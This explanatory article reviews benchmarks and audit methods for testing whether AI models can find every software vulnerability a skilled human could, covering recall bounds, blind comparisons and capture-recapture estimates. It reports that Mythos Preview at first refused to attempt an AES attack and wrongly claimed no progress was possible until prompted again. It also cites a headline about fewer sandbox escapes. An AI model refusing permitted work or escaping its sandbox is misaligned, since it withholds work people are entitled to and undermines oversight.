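MDASH failed to spot the bug in only eight of the failed cases. The causes of the 34 failures at the proof stage included complicated file formats, builds that took too long, and crashes that happened on Microsoft's machine but not in the benchmark's test environment. Many of these 34 cases would count as found if testers accepted a correct written description as a match. However, some of MDASH's successes may be crashes from a different bug, so the results don't show that it recognises all but 18 of the 1,507 bugs.

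Strict validation saves people from checking false reports, but the ten failures at this stage show that it can also reject real bugs, which then count as misses. In one case, an auditor agent correctly reported that the program might use memory after releasing it, but described this only as a risk if some other code released the memory. The validating agents found no such code and rejected the report. When Microsoft tried again with GPT-5.5, the model identified the line that released the memory.

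Microsoft reran the 52 failures with newer models. The best combination, which used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build the demonstrations, solved 23 of them. Microsoft projects an overall score of 98.1% if the newer models also solve every task the old ones did. Rerunning only the failures can't lower the score, and the old models might also have solved some of them on a second try. To measure the improvement, Microsoft would have to rerun all 1,507 tasks with both sets of models.

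### Can small models match Mythos Preview?

Hints were also central to a dispute that began soon after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, when critics asked whether cheaper models could have found the same bugs. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that cheaper models could do much of the work of finding them. Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities and so has an interest in the answer.

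AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the function containing a FreeBSD bug that Anthropic had showcased, along with some explanation of where the function's input comes from. Each model got a single prompt and no tools. All eight found the bug, including one that cost only $0.11 per million tokens. The result is strong, but it covers only one bug, which Fort calls straightforward.

The models did worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug, which depends on very large numbers wrapping around to small ones. The prompt included a hint to consider wraparound. Of the eight models, one recovered the whole chain of reasoning and another recovered part. One of the other six called the code secure.

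After a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a bug in the fixed FreeBSD function, AISLE gave the fixed version to seven models. In 13 of 19 runs, the model reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. Only one model was right in all three of its runs, and three runs are too few to rule out a long-run accuracy as low as 37%.

Those false alarms matter because Fort proposes running cheap models over everything instead of having one expensive model look in the right places. If a model wrongly flagged 68% of sound functions, as these did on average, a scan of 10,000 sound functions would produce about 6,800 false reports. Checking them at two hours each would take people nearly 14,000 hours. The rate may be much lower for ordinary functions than for one that recently had a bug. Fort says the system around the model has to catch such errors, which is why AISLE considers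 that system more important than the model.

Fort acknowledges that the models' results are an upper bound on their performance in a fully autonomous scan, since they received the right function and sometimes a hint. But Fort argues that a good harness narrows the search in a similar way before querying a model.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested models with less help. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, ran five models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) on the same two bugs, eight times each. One version of the test gave the models the whole file and a simple request to find the vulnerability, and the other gave them only the function that contained it.

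With the whole file, no run produced a complete description of either bug. How bad the result looks depends on the matching rule:

| What counts as a match, with the whole file | OpenBSD, 40 runs | FreeBSD, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The report mentions the right function | 11 | 10 |
| The right function is the main finding, with part of the explanation | 1 | 2 |
| The explanation is complete | 0 | 0 |

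Given only the function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the FreeBSD bug's mechanism in all 16 of their runs. On the OpenBSD bug, DeepSeek R1 once described everything that was wrong but then concluded that the code was safe.

The OpenBSD bug appears in several tests, so it shows how results change as the models get less help:

| Test | What the models received | Complete finds of the OpenBSD bug |
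|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function and a hint about wraparound | 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | The function | 3 of 40 runs |
| Semgrep | The whole file | 0 of 40 runs |
| David and Gervais | The whole file and tools for reading code | 0 of 9 attempts |

The tests used different models and matching rules, so the hints don't explain all the differences. Within Semgrep's test, though, the same models did much better when somebody had already chosen the function.

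David and Gervais had mixed results on the other bugs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in five of 18 attempts, finding the FreeBSD bug in all three tries and one FFmpeg bug in two of three. A model they call Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once in 18 attempts, and Kimi K2 never did. But the identifier they give for the Claude model belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so its result is probably weak evidence about Opus 4.7. The models usually settled on a different plausible flaw in the right file early in the attempt.

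The older models might still have found the bugs with Anthropic's budget. Eight failures in a row can't rule out a success rate of up to 31% per run. A model with a 1% chance of finding the OpenBSD bug in each independent run would have only an 8% chance of finding it in eight runs, but would almost certainly find it in Anthropic's 1,000 runs. Vidoc Security reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD bug in its tests, while GPT-5.4 did not. Both models reproduced the FreeBSD bug, and both only partly identified bugs in FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, an encryption library. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

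### The "Will It Mythos?" benchmark

A larger set of bugs comes from *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a benchmark on the personal blog "I've done some things". Its author collected nine bugs that Anthropic credits to Mythos and that, as far as the author could tell, became public after the other models' training data ended. The models had to audit the file containing each bug. They could read the rest of the project but received no description of what to look for. The author removed the change history but left the models with network access, so they could have looked up the answers. The author saw no sign that they did.

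In the original test, each model had one run per bug. The author later gave Google's Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, several attempts and reported the results in Hacker News comments. Gemma consistently found four of the nine bugs and occasionally found two more, sometimes describing them inaccurately. Only Mythos found the remaining three. The author tentatively concluded that Mythos was better than the public models of the time, but that those models could already do much of the work.

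Mythos gets nine out of nine automatically, because the set contains only bugs it found. A set of bugs found by Gemma might make Mythos look worse. But the author also kept only bugs that Opus 4.7 could recognise when told where to look and what was wrong. This may have made the other models look better by excluding bugs that Opus couldn't understand.

Fort's test, David and Gervais's test, and Semgrep's April test also used bugs linked to Mythos Preview. They can help settle whether Mythos was unusual, but only tests that use bugs from other sources can reveal any that people find and Mythos misses.

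### Mythos on 144 confirmed flaws

Semgrep later ran a test that could expose such misses. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) covers insecure direct object references, which are flaws that let a user open somebody else's records by changing an identifier, such as an invoice number. Semgrep had 275 suspected cases in four codebases, and human reviewers had confirmed 144 of them.

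Semgrep ran Mythos inside Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, because it had no other access to the model. Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws (13.9% recall), and 80% of its reports were correct. Of 17 configurations without a custom Semgrep harness, it ranked fifth for the share of correct reports but fifteenth for recall. Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, at 38.2%.

This looks much worse than any of Microsoft's results. The 124 missed flaws don't refute the category reading, since Mythos found 20 flaws of the same kind. They would refute the every-bug reading for this product and budget if people had originally found them. Semgrep says that people reviewed every case, but it doesn't say how it first found them, and confirming a suspected flaw is easier than finding it.

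The ranking is also less certain than it looks. Claude Security looks for many kinds of vulnerability, so it may have devoted little of its search to this one. Semgrep used a language model to match Mythos's reports to the known flaws, but used a fixed procedure for the other models. It also couldn't determine what the Mythos scan cost. The harness can matter more than the model. When Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses, the highest recall was 6.5 times the lowest, and in one harness the model did worse than Mythos. Semgrep sells one of the harnesses and kept it out of the main ranking for that reason.

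The test is still useful because it started with a list of flaws that didn't depend on Mythos. Without that list, a high share of correct reports would have looked impressive, and nobody would have known about the 124 misses.

### Tests in the developers' system cards

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names four cybersecurity tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Firefox 147 and OSS-Fuzz. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 on almost all the tests reported in the card.

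Three of the four tests measure how well a model exploits bugs. The Firefox 147 test starts with 50 vulnerabilities that people or models have already found in the browser's JavaScript engine, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. A model gets five attempts to exploit each one, so Mythos Preview's 181 working exploits came from 250 attempts. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which Epoch AI used in its June review, also test exploitation.

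The OSS-Fuzz test comes closer to measuring discovery, because the model has to make open-source programs crash. But the model can succeed on a program by finding its easiest bug and missing the rest. A score of 80% would mean that the model crashed four programs in five, not that it found 80% of their bugs.

Anthropic again reported better vulnerability discovery when it released Mythos 5.2 in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The model scored 89.6% on rediscovering known vulnerabilities, which leaves about a tenth of the test unsolved. This is the most relevant figure because a test on known bugs can show what a model misses. Whether the unsolved part counts against the claim that the model can find every vulnerability a skilled human could find depends on how people found those bugs, and on what hints and budget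 the model had.

Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that a model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems without human help. A model could do that and still miss most of the bugs in each system, so reaching this level doesn't show that it can find every vulnerability a skilled human could.

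In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware without planted bugs. Each challenge set a goal, such as getting past a system's defences, which might require the model to discover a new vulnerability or exploit a known one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the "Elite" group. These failures are a reason not to assume that the newest models can find everything, but testers could count them as misses only if they knew that skilled people had solved the same challenges by finding a vulnerability that the model had overlooked.

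## Testing every kind of vulnerability

The planted and historical bugs in these tests cover only some kinds of vulnerability. Holley's statement is about every category, so testing it requires a list of categories and enough known bugs in each one.

### Drawing up the list

The obvious starting point is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the mistakes that cause vulnerabilities. The American non-profit MITRE maintains it, and each entry has a number, such as CWE-862 for a missing permission check. Because the catalogue already exists, testers can't redraw the categories to suit their results. But some entries are subtypes of others, one bug can fit several entries, and somebody has to assign the labels. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) studied flaws in the firmware of security chips and assigned the CWE labels themselves, partly because most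 of the public advisories listed none.

*Discovery or Memorization?* uses a shorter list, which groups vulnerabilities by how specific the broken rule is to one application:

| Group | What the flaw breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level | The rules of the programming language's runtime | The program writes outside the memory set aside for it |
| Generic application | The safe use of a common component, such as a database | Text from a web form runs as a database command |
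| Business logic | A rule that belongs to one application | A customer can read another customer's invoices |

This list suits the claim because finding the different groups of vulnerabilities takes different knowledge. A model can learn from other programs what a memory error looks like, but it has to work out each application's own rules from scratch.

A vulnerability can belong to more than one group. Park and Yun cite V8's developers, who say that its vulnerabilities are usually logic bugs that an attacker can turn into memory errors, and rarely simple memory errors. Testers need a rule for these cases, such as classifying each bug by the programmer's original mistake.

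### How many bugs of each kind

Suppose a model finds all 100 bugs in a test. The 95% lower confidence bound on its recall is then 97%. But if the test covers 20 kinds of vulnerability with five bugs each, the bound for any one kind is 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. The model could miss nearly half the bugs of that kind and still have found all five by luck.

Even 55% is too high for a claim about all 20 kinds together. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too high, so at least one of the 20 could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once, testers can allow each only a 0.25% chance of error, which lowers each bound to 30%.

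| Bugs of each kind, none missed | Total for 20 kinds | Lower bound for one kind | Lower bound for all 20 kinds at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 55% | 30% |
| 29 | 580 | 90% | 81% |
| 57 | 1,140 | 95% | 90% |

Testers should also divide each kind by how hard its bugs are for people to find, because otherwise the test might include only easy bugs of some kinds. With three levels of difficulty, 20 kinds become 60 groups, which would require 1,740 bugs at 29 per group. Using the three broad kinds instead gives nine groups and 261 bugs. That is more realistic, but the result for a broad group may not show that the model fails on a narrow kind within it. Testers could start with the broad groups, look for any narrow kind in which the model found nothing, and then collect new bugs of that kind for a second test.

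### Breaking an application's own rules

Graylog, a program for managing logs, had a typical business-logic flaw. Access tokens let software act on a user's behalf, and users with read-only access were supposed to create them only for their own accounts. The server checked whether a user could create tokens, but not whether the token was for that user's account. An ordinary user could therefore get a token with an administrator's powers.

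Like other logic bugs, such flaws cause no crash, and the server responds as it does to a legitimate request. To find this one, a searcher has to notice that users have different permissions, work out the rule about tokens, and test whether the server enforces it. The searcher can't simply compare the code with the rule, because the check that would have expressed the rule is missing.

Scoring is also harder. For Graylog, the test has to establish who made the request, who owns the new token, and whether the token is real. Experts may also disagree about whether a behaviour breaks a rule. In MacDonald and colleagues' study, at least two reviewers judged each of 56 findings from AI tools. They agreed only 51% of the time, which was no better than chance. One reviewer cared more about whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself, and another about whether a required safeguard was missing.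 The researchers later checked the 26 disputed findings against the code and the project's threat model, and accepted 20 of them. Testers should therefore write down an application's security rules before the search begins.

### AnonVul

In October 2026, *Discovery or Memorization?* introduced AnonVul, a benchmark made up entirely of business-logic vulnerabilities. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University started with 154 flaws made public between January 2025 and March 2026 and managed to rebuild 132 of them in working applications. The flaws span nine programming languages and 36 CWE entries, so many entries have too few cases for a useful bound.

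To stop models from recognising published flaws, the researchers removed product names, version numbers and combinations of details that could identify the software. For example, they renamed Graylog "operations-console" and changed 13 other details. They kept the roles, permissions and workflows because a searcher needs those to work out the rules. They then replayed a known attack to confirm that it still worked on the disguised application and that the official fix still stopped it.

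Hidden monitors checked for the forbidden result itself, such as a changed record or protected data reaching the wrong user. The researchers required that no monitor trigger during normal use or when they tried the attack on the fixed version. They reviewed every run and found no incorrect monitor results.

Six systems tried each flaw twice, once with access only to the running application and once with its source code as well. Each attempt could take up to 20 minutes and cost up to $5.

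| Model | Success without source code | Success with source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |

The best score, 23.11%, is the share of attempts that succeeded. In the setting closest to an audit, where it had the source code, Opus 4.8 found 35 of the 132 flaws. The six systems together found 63 and missed the other 69.

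Models failed most often because they never identified the rule. This explained about a third of the 1,353 failed attempts, and 59% of those by Opus 4.8. In Gitea, a program for hosting code, a user with read-only access could retrieve a release that its owner hadn't published. GPT-5.4 reported four other real flaws in one attempt but never identified the rule that this user shouldn't have access to the release. AnonVul gives no credit for other real flaws, so its scores understate how many vulnerabilities the models found.

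**A larger budget.** The researchers took ten flaws that none of the six systems had found, raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50, and added two newer models. Only eight of the 160 scheduled attempts succeeded, although safeguards blocked 21 attempts, including every one by GPT-6 Astra. Five of the successes stayed within the old limits, so they came from a newer model or a luckier run by an old one, not from the extra budget. Each model had only one attempt per flaw in each setting, so the test shows little about what many repeated runs would find.

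On 20 of the flaws, models succeeded in 51 of 240 attempts (21.25%) when the software's name was hidden, and in 98 of 240 (40.83%) when it was restored. On Copyparty, a file server, successes rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12. But names can also mislead a model, and 17 attempts that had succeeded without names failed with them. On Gitea, Kimi K2.6 spent its time on old published flaws unrelated to the target.

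Some of this increase may come from the model remembering the published flaw, which wouldn't help it find an unknown one. Some probably comes from knowing the product, and human auditors also know which product they are auditing. A test of Holley's claim should therefore leave the names in and use recent flaws to prevent memorisation.

AnonVul's results are evidence that none of these six systems, at this budget, can find every bug a skilled human could, provided that people found at least one of the flaws each system missed. The results don't rule out that the systems can find some bugs of every kind, because every system found some business-logic flaws. A possible exception is a narrower kind of flaw, in which the key step is to interpret meaning or context. No system found any of these in the main test, but the published rates imply that the test included only about six.

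The benchmark can't test the difficulty reading or the speed reading, because no people searched under the same limits. At $100 an hour, $5 pays for three minutes of a professional's time, and in 20 minutes a professional might find few of these flaws in an unfamiliar application. The main test also didn't include Mythos Preview or any of the newest models. In the closest result for Mythos, from Semgrep, the model found 20 of 144 flaws that let users open other people's records.

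### Hardware and firmware

MacDonald and colleagues tested models on Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a data-centre chip that checks the system's software before it runs. They collected 34 security bugs that developers had fixed after the models' training data ended. In a single scan using their harness, Google's Gemini 4 Argon found all five bugs with published CVEs and 12 of the 22 fixed without a CVE. It found none of the other seven, whose fixes added extra protection, such as wiping a secret from memory after use.

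The searching agents did report two of those seven, but the reviewing agents rejected them because they saw no way for an attacker to read the leftover secrets. The zero therefore doesn't show that the model can't find this category. These two count as misses only if the claim covers missing safeguards. Even if the searching agents had reported none of the seven, that would be compatible with a recall of up to 35%. An early version of the same AI system had also discovered one of the five CVEs, so the list isn't purely a record of what people can find.

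*SecRTL-Bench* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a broader range of hardware flaws. It used AI agents to plant 413 flaws in open-source chip designs, covering 31 CWE entries, or about 13 flaws per entry. None of the nine models tested, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did well on every entry. The best overall score was 59.83 out of 100, but that score also depends on locating and repairing the flaw, so it doesn't measure recall.

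The separate scores are also hard to interpret. Opus 5.5 scored 90.93% for recognising whether a design had a flaw, but only 4.59% for pointing to the right lines. A model that called every design vulnerable would be right about 60% of them. GPT-6 Astra's score for locating flaws rose from 22% to 69% when the researchers told it that a flaw was present. No people took the test, so it can show where models are weak but not whether people would do better.

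The code in hardware tests can give away the answer, much as product names do in software tests. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected 83% of the flaws in a hardware security contest by spotting textual differences in the code instead of reasoning about security. When the researchers disguised the code completely without changing what it did, accuracy fell by 78.6%.

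There is less evidence about physical attacks, such as working out a secret key from a chip's power use. *CESBench* (2026) points out that existing hardware benchmarks don't test whether models can reason about a design's resistance to such attacks.

### Cryptography and connected systems

Mythos Preview has found flaws in the mathematics of encryption, a kind of vulnerability that a model might be expected to miss. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affects systems in use. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness, which Mythos Preview found in about 60 hours of work. For HAWK's smallest keys, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38.

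Each result cost about $100,000 in computing. On AES, the model at first refused to try, responding that nobody could improve on the known attacks. It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly prompted it to look for new ideas. A tester who had stopped at the first refusal would have wrongly recorded that the model couldn't handle this category.

Another candidate is flaws that span several programs. Many large applications consist of small services that call one another, and each may be written on the assumption that another has already checked the user's permissions. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis*, built a harness that traces requests from one service to the next. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, an old model, the harness found 17 of 20 known flaws in four applications. The harness was the first to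 find two of those 20, so a fairer figure is 15 of 18, which gives a lower bound on recall of 62%.

The system had up to ten hours per application and knew which kind of flaw to look for, so its score isn't comparable with AnonVul's. Its three misses had different causes, so they don't suggest a single kind of flaw that it can't find. One involved an unusual way of calling a sensitive operation, another a path through the code that the system failed to trace, and the third a web framework's special handling of addresses.

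Cryptographic protocols are a more direct challenge to Mythos. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that sends the same certificate or login token to many libraries and looks for disagreements. If one library accepts a certificate that the others reject, that is a sign of a possible flaw, just as a crash is a sign of a possible memory error. The system found two serious flaws in wolfSSL that let it accept certificates it should have rejected. Mythos had recently audited wolfSSL but, according to Villa and colleagues, had not found either flaw.

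The researchers then asked two coding agents, one using Opus 4.8 and the other GPT-5.5, to look for a certificate flaw in wolfSSL. In 60 runs, some with hints, the agents found the subtler of the two flaws only once. Chai also runs on ordinary models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the search method probably matters more here than the choice of model.

Chai also looks for flaws that arise between a library and the applications that use it. One library accepts two spellings of the same login token, which is harmless by itself. But an application using it blocked cancelled tokens by their exact spelling, so a cancelled token still worked when spelled the other way. Someone who reads only one of the two programs may see nothing wrong.

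The wolfSSL flaws are the best candidates here for bugs that Mythos missed, but they don't yet refute the claim. An AI system found them, so somebody would have to show that skilled people could find them unaided. It also matters whether the Mythos audit covered the certificate code and how large its budget was.

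## Running people and the model side by side

A side-by-side audit can provide the evidence of what people can find that was missing for the wolfSSL flaws. People and the model search the same code separately, and testers compare the results. Every vulnerability that only the people found counts as a miss by the model.

The audit has five steps:

1. Testers freeze one version of the code and write down the scope, the budgets and the rules for matching reports.
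2. The people and the model search that version without any contact.
3. Each side seals its findings at the deadline.
4. Independent judges reject false reports and merge duplicates.
5. Testers count the bugs that both sides found and those that only one side found.

Suppose ten people search for 100 hours each, and the model gets a budget worth the same as their time. After judging, the model is credited with 60 bugs and the people with 40, including 30 that both found. Together they found 70 different bugs, 30 found only by the model and 10 only by the people.

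Freezing the code matters because if Mozilla fixes a bug halfway through, the slower side can no longer find it. Mozilla would still need to hear about serious bugs at once. It could fix them in the current Firefox while both sides, without access to the updates, keep searching the old copy. Ideally, neither side has searched that copy before.

### Rules that have to come first

If testers settle the scope after seeing the results, they will know which side each decision helps. Suppose the people found ten bugs that the model didn't, and three of those are missing safeguards, such as a secret left in memory after use. Ruling those three out of scope would cut the model's misses from ten to seven.

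The matching rule matters just as much, since two reports can describe one vulnerability in very different words. Testers could say that two reports match if a single fix would stop both. A stricter rule might require both to name the same line of code. In the example, five matches more or fewer would make a large difference:

| Matching rule | Found by both | Missed by the model | Recall on the people's bugs |
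|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 25 | 15 | 63% |
| As planned | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Looser | 35 | 5 | 88% |

### Sealing the results

At the deadline, each side puts its findings in a file and publishes the file's cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, so publishing the hash reveals nothing about unfixed bugs. When judging starts, each side hands over its file, and the judges recompute the hash to check that nothing has changed. Changing even one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

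Each side should add a long random number to its file before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed a short report word for word could confirm the guess.

Unless a hash seals each side's findings, someone who has seen the model's results could turn a vague suspicion into a human find. The model's operators could do the same by searching its logs for a discarded idea that matches a bug the people reported. A participant could still hash several files and reveal the best one, so testers should accept only one hash from each participant. A hash also can't prove that nobody saw the other side's findings before the deadline, so the two sides need separate systems.

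The model's logs should go into the sealed file too. If the model detected a bug but its checking stage rejected the report, as sometimes happened with Microsoft's MDASH, the bug still counts as a miss, but its developers can use the logs to see which stage to repair.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), a study of incomplete computer logs, used similar precautions. Its author published a signed copy of the analysis rules before the main runs, and later a hash of each folder of results. The signed copy was only on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the author acknowledges that GitHub's timestamp was the only one on it that the author didn't control. Testers of a disputed claim could send their hashes to several organisations.

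### Judging the reports

The judges shouldn't know whether a finding came from a person or the model. A model's reports are often easy to recognise, so testers should first put all the reports into the same format. At least two judges should then independently try to reproduce each finding.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure to rate severity in a penetration-testing study. Two experts independently rated 128 findings and agreed on 115 (90%), and a third expert helped resolve the rest.

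Testers could use a language model to match the reports, but they would need to check its work. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judged whether findings matched known vulnerabilities, and it agreed with two human annotators in 48 of 50 cases. In the other two, the model rejected a correct match. In a side-by-side audit, that kind of error would make a bug that both sides found look like a miss, so people should recheck every apparent miss by hand, which in the example means only ten checks.

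According to *SoK* (2026), an outside security firm confirmed 96% of the findings from Aikido Attack, a commercial AI agent. But experts who see only a model's reports can't count the vulnerabilities it missed.

### What the counts say about the claim

The model found 30 of the 40 bugs that people found, a recall of 75%. If the 40 bugs are independent draws from the bugs that such people find, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 86%. The interval should be wider if several bugs come from the same underlying mistake.

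The model missed ten bugs that people found, so with these budgets it does not find every bug a skilled human could. People did not find everything the model could either, since 30 bugs were found only by the model. At a recall of 86%, the model would miss about one in seven of the bugs that such people find.

Testers can also look at what the missed bugs have in common. Suppose eight of the people's 40 bugs are missing permission checks, and the model found none of those eight but 30 of the other 32. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its recall for missing permission checks is then 31%. This is good evidence of a weakness in that category, provided the testers listed the category in advance. To test whether the model misses bugs because they are hard to find, testers can sort the people's bugs by the hours each took to find.

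### Estimating what both sides missed

Holley's forecast that defenders will be able to find every defect depends on the bugs that neither the people nor the model found, but the claim that the model can find everything a skilled human could does not. The overlap between the people's list and the model's list gives a rough idea of how many bugs remain unfound.

The method is the one that ecologists use to count fish. The model found three quarters of the people's bugs. If those bugs are a fair sample of all the bugs in the program, the model also found three quarters of the total. Its 60 bugs would then be three quarters of 80. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

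total ≈ 60 × 40 / 30 = 80

The two sides found 70 different bugs, so about 10 remain.

Software engineers have used such "capture–recapture" methods since 1992. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains, Eick and colleagues treated the defects that each inspector found as one catch. The same paper gives Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples and, in the example, estimates a total of (61 × 41) / 31 − 1, or about 79.7 bugs. The standard variance formula, which *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies to a count of betting markets, gives a 95% interval of about 70 to 89. The number of bugs missed by both sides could therefore be between 0 and 19.

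That interval covers only random variation. The simple estimate also depends on the matching rule, and would be 96 with the stricter rule and 69 with the looser one. False positives that the judges miss raise the estimate. If ten of the model's 60 bugs were false, the estimate should have been 50 × 40 / 30, or 67.

### Shared blind spots and unequal difficulty

The estimate is also too low if both sides tend to find the easy bugs first. The table shows how far off it can be, using a program with 100 bugs that produces exactly the results in the example:

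| | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Model finds | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| People find | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Both find | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Neither finds | 2 | 28 | 30 |

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is still 80, but the true total is 100, and the two sides have missed 30 bugs rather than 10.

Bugs that neither side can find are an even worse problem, because they don't affect the counts. The program could contain another 200 of them, and the results would still be 60, 40 and 30. People and models may well miss some of the same bugs, since models learn from what people have written about vulnerabilities.

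The study of incomplete logs could measure how far shared gaps can throw off an estimate because the true number of actions was known. It replayed recorded sessions of AI agents and cut off two logs at the same moment, so that both lost many of the same actions. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions. Chapman's estimate from the two logs was on average 54 actions too low, and its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

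A related estimator that added a different kind of evidence, the traces the actions had left in the system, raised the number of correct intervals to 269 of 277. The author had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. But in simulations where those traces were also less likely to show the lost actions, the share of correct intervals dropped to about 19%, and nothing in the output indicated the problem. Testers could similarly add a fuzzer as a third searcher alongside the people and the model. It would help most with memory errors, since fuzzers miss most logic bugs too.

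The estimate of 80 bugs can be too high as well as too low. If the model is good at memory errors and the people are good at logic bugs, their lists will overlap less than two random samples would, which raises the estimate. In the extreme case, the 70 known bugs are all there are.

Searchers seem to specialise in different types of vulnerability. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares AI models with a code scanner sold by the security company Snyk. Claude Opus 4.6, on its medium setting, matched all of the scanner's findings for ten of 17 types of vulnerability and none for four others.

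### Counting bugs like species

Testers can learn more by keeping each person's list separate. In *STADS*, Böhme treats software testing like a biological survey in which each new discovery is a species. The species that turn up only once are the most informative, because if there are many of them, the survey has probably missed others.

The Good–Turing estimator estimates the chance that the next valid finding will be a new bug. It is roughly the number of bugs found exactly once, divided by the number of valid findings so far, including duplicates. Suppose the ten people submitted 100 valid findings covering 40 different bugs, and 16 of those bugs appeared only once. The next valid finding then has about a 16% chance of being a new bug.

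Another estimator, by the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum for the number of unseen species and allows some to be harder to find than others. With k people, f₁ bugs found by one person and f₂ bugs found by exactly two, the minimum is

(k − 1)/k × f₁² / (2f₂)

If f₂ is 8, this comes to 0.9 × 256 / 16, or about 14. Similar people could therefore find at least about 14 more bugs if enough of them searched. The model may already have found some of those, but any it hasn't found would be further misses. The count of ten misses applies only to these ten people, and a larger group would probably raise it.

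False positives can greatly inflate such estimates. Two searchers rarely make the same mistake, so a false report looks like a rare bug. In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) reports that the security company Echo had Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 scan the same versions of three open-source projects. Filtering reduced 446 findings to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two and 100 by only one. Chao's formula would put the number of unseen issues at 167 or more. If 40 of the 100 were false, that minimum would fall to 60.

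The same estimators also work on repeated runs of one model. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings, and together they covered 243 locations in the code. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next finding has about a 4% chance of being new, which suggests the search was nearly complete.

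But that version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, and the first filter passed only five of them to the language model, so more runs of the model could never have found the other 16. The paper therefore treats its estimate of 302 reachable findings as the limit of what the scanner could find, not as the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow.

### A model and a fuzzer on V8

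In October 2026, Google's security research team, Project Zero, published *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), which compares BigSleep, an AI system that looks for bugs, with a fuzzer rather than with people. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, is built for JavaScript engines, and Google uses both tools on Chrome's V8 engine. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing new code within hours. BigSleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes and writes a test case for each bug it finds.

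Groß counted the reports from April to September 2026. The leader changed twice as the counting rule became stricter:

| What counts | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 45 | 37 |

Many of BigSleep's early reports described real bugs in V8's configuration that had little effect on security, such as a faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. Many of Fuzzilli's reports were probably duplicates. In one case, Google's software filed two crashes as separate bugs because they looked slightly different, but fixing one also stopped the other. A rule that groups reports by their fix would have merged them.

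Groß first measured the overlap by looking in Chrome's bug tracker for vulnerabilities that both tools had reported, which gave 25%. This method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that V8 kept changing, so once developers fixed a bug that one tool had found, the other could no longer report it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that both tools could in principle find roughly 60% of them.

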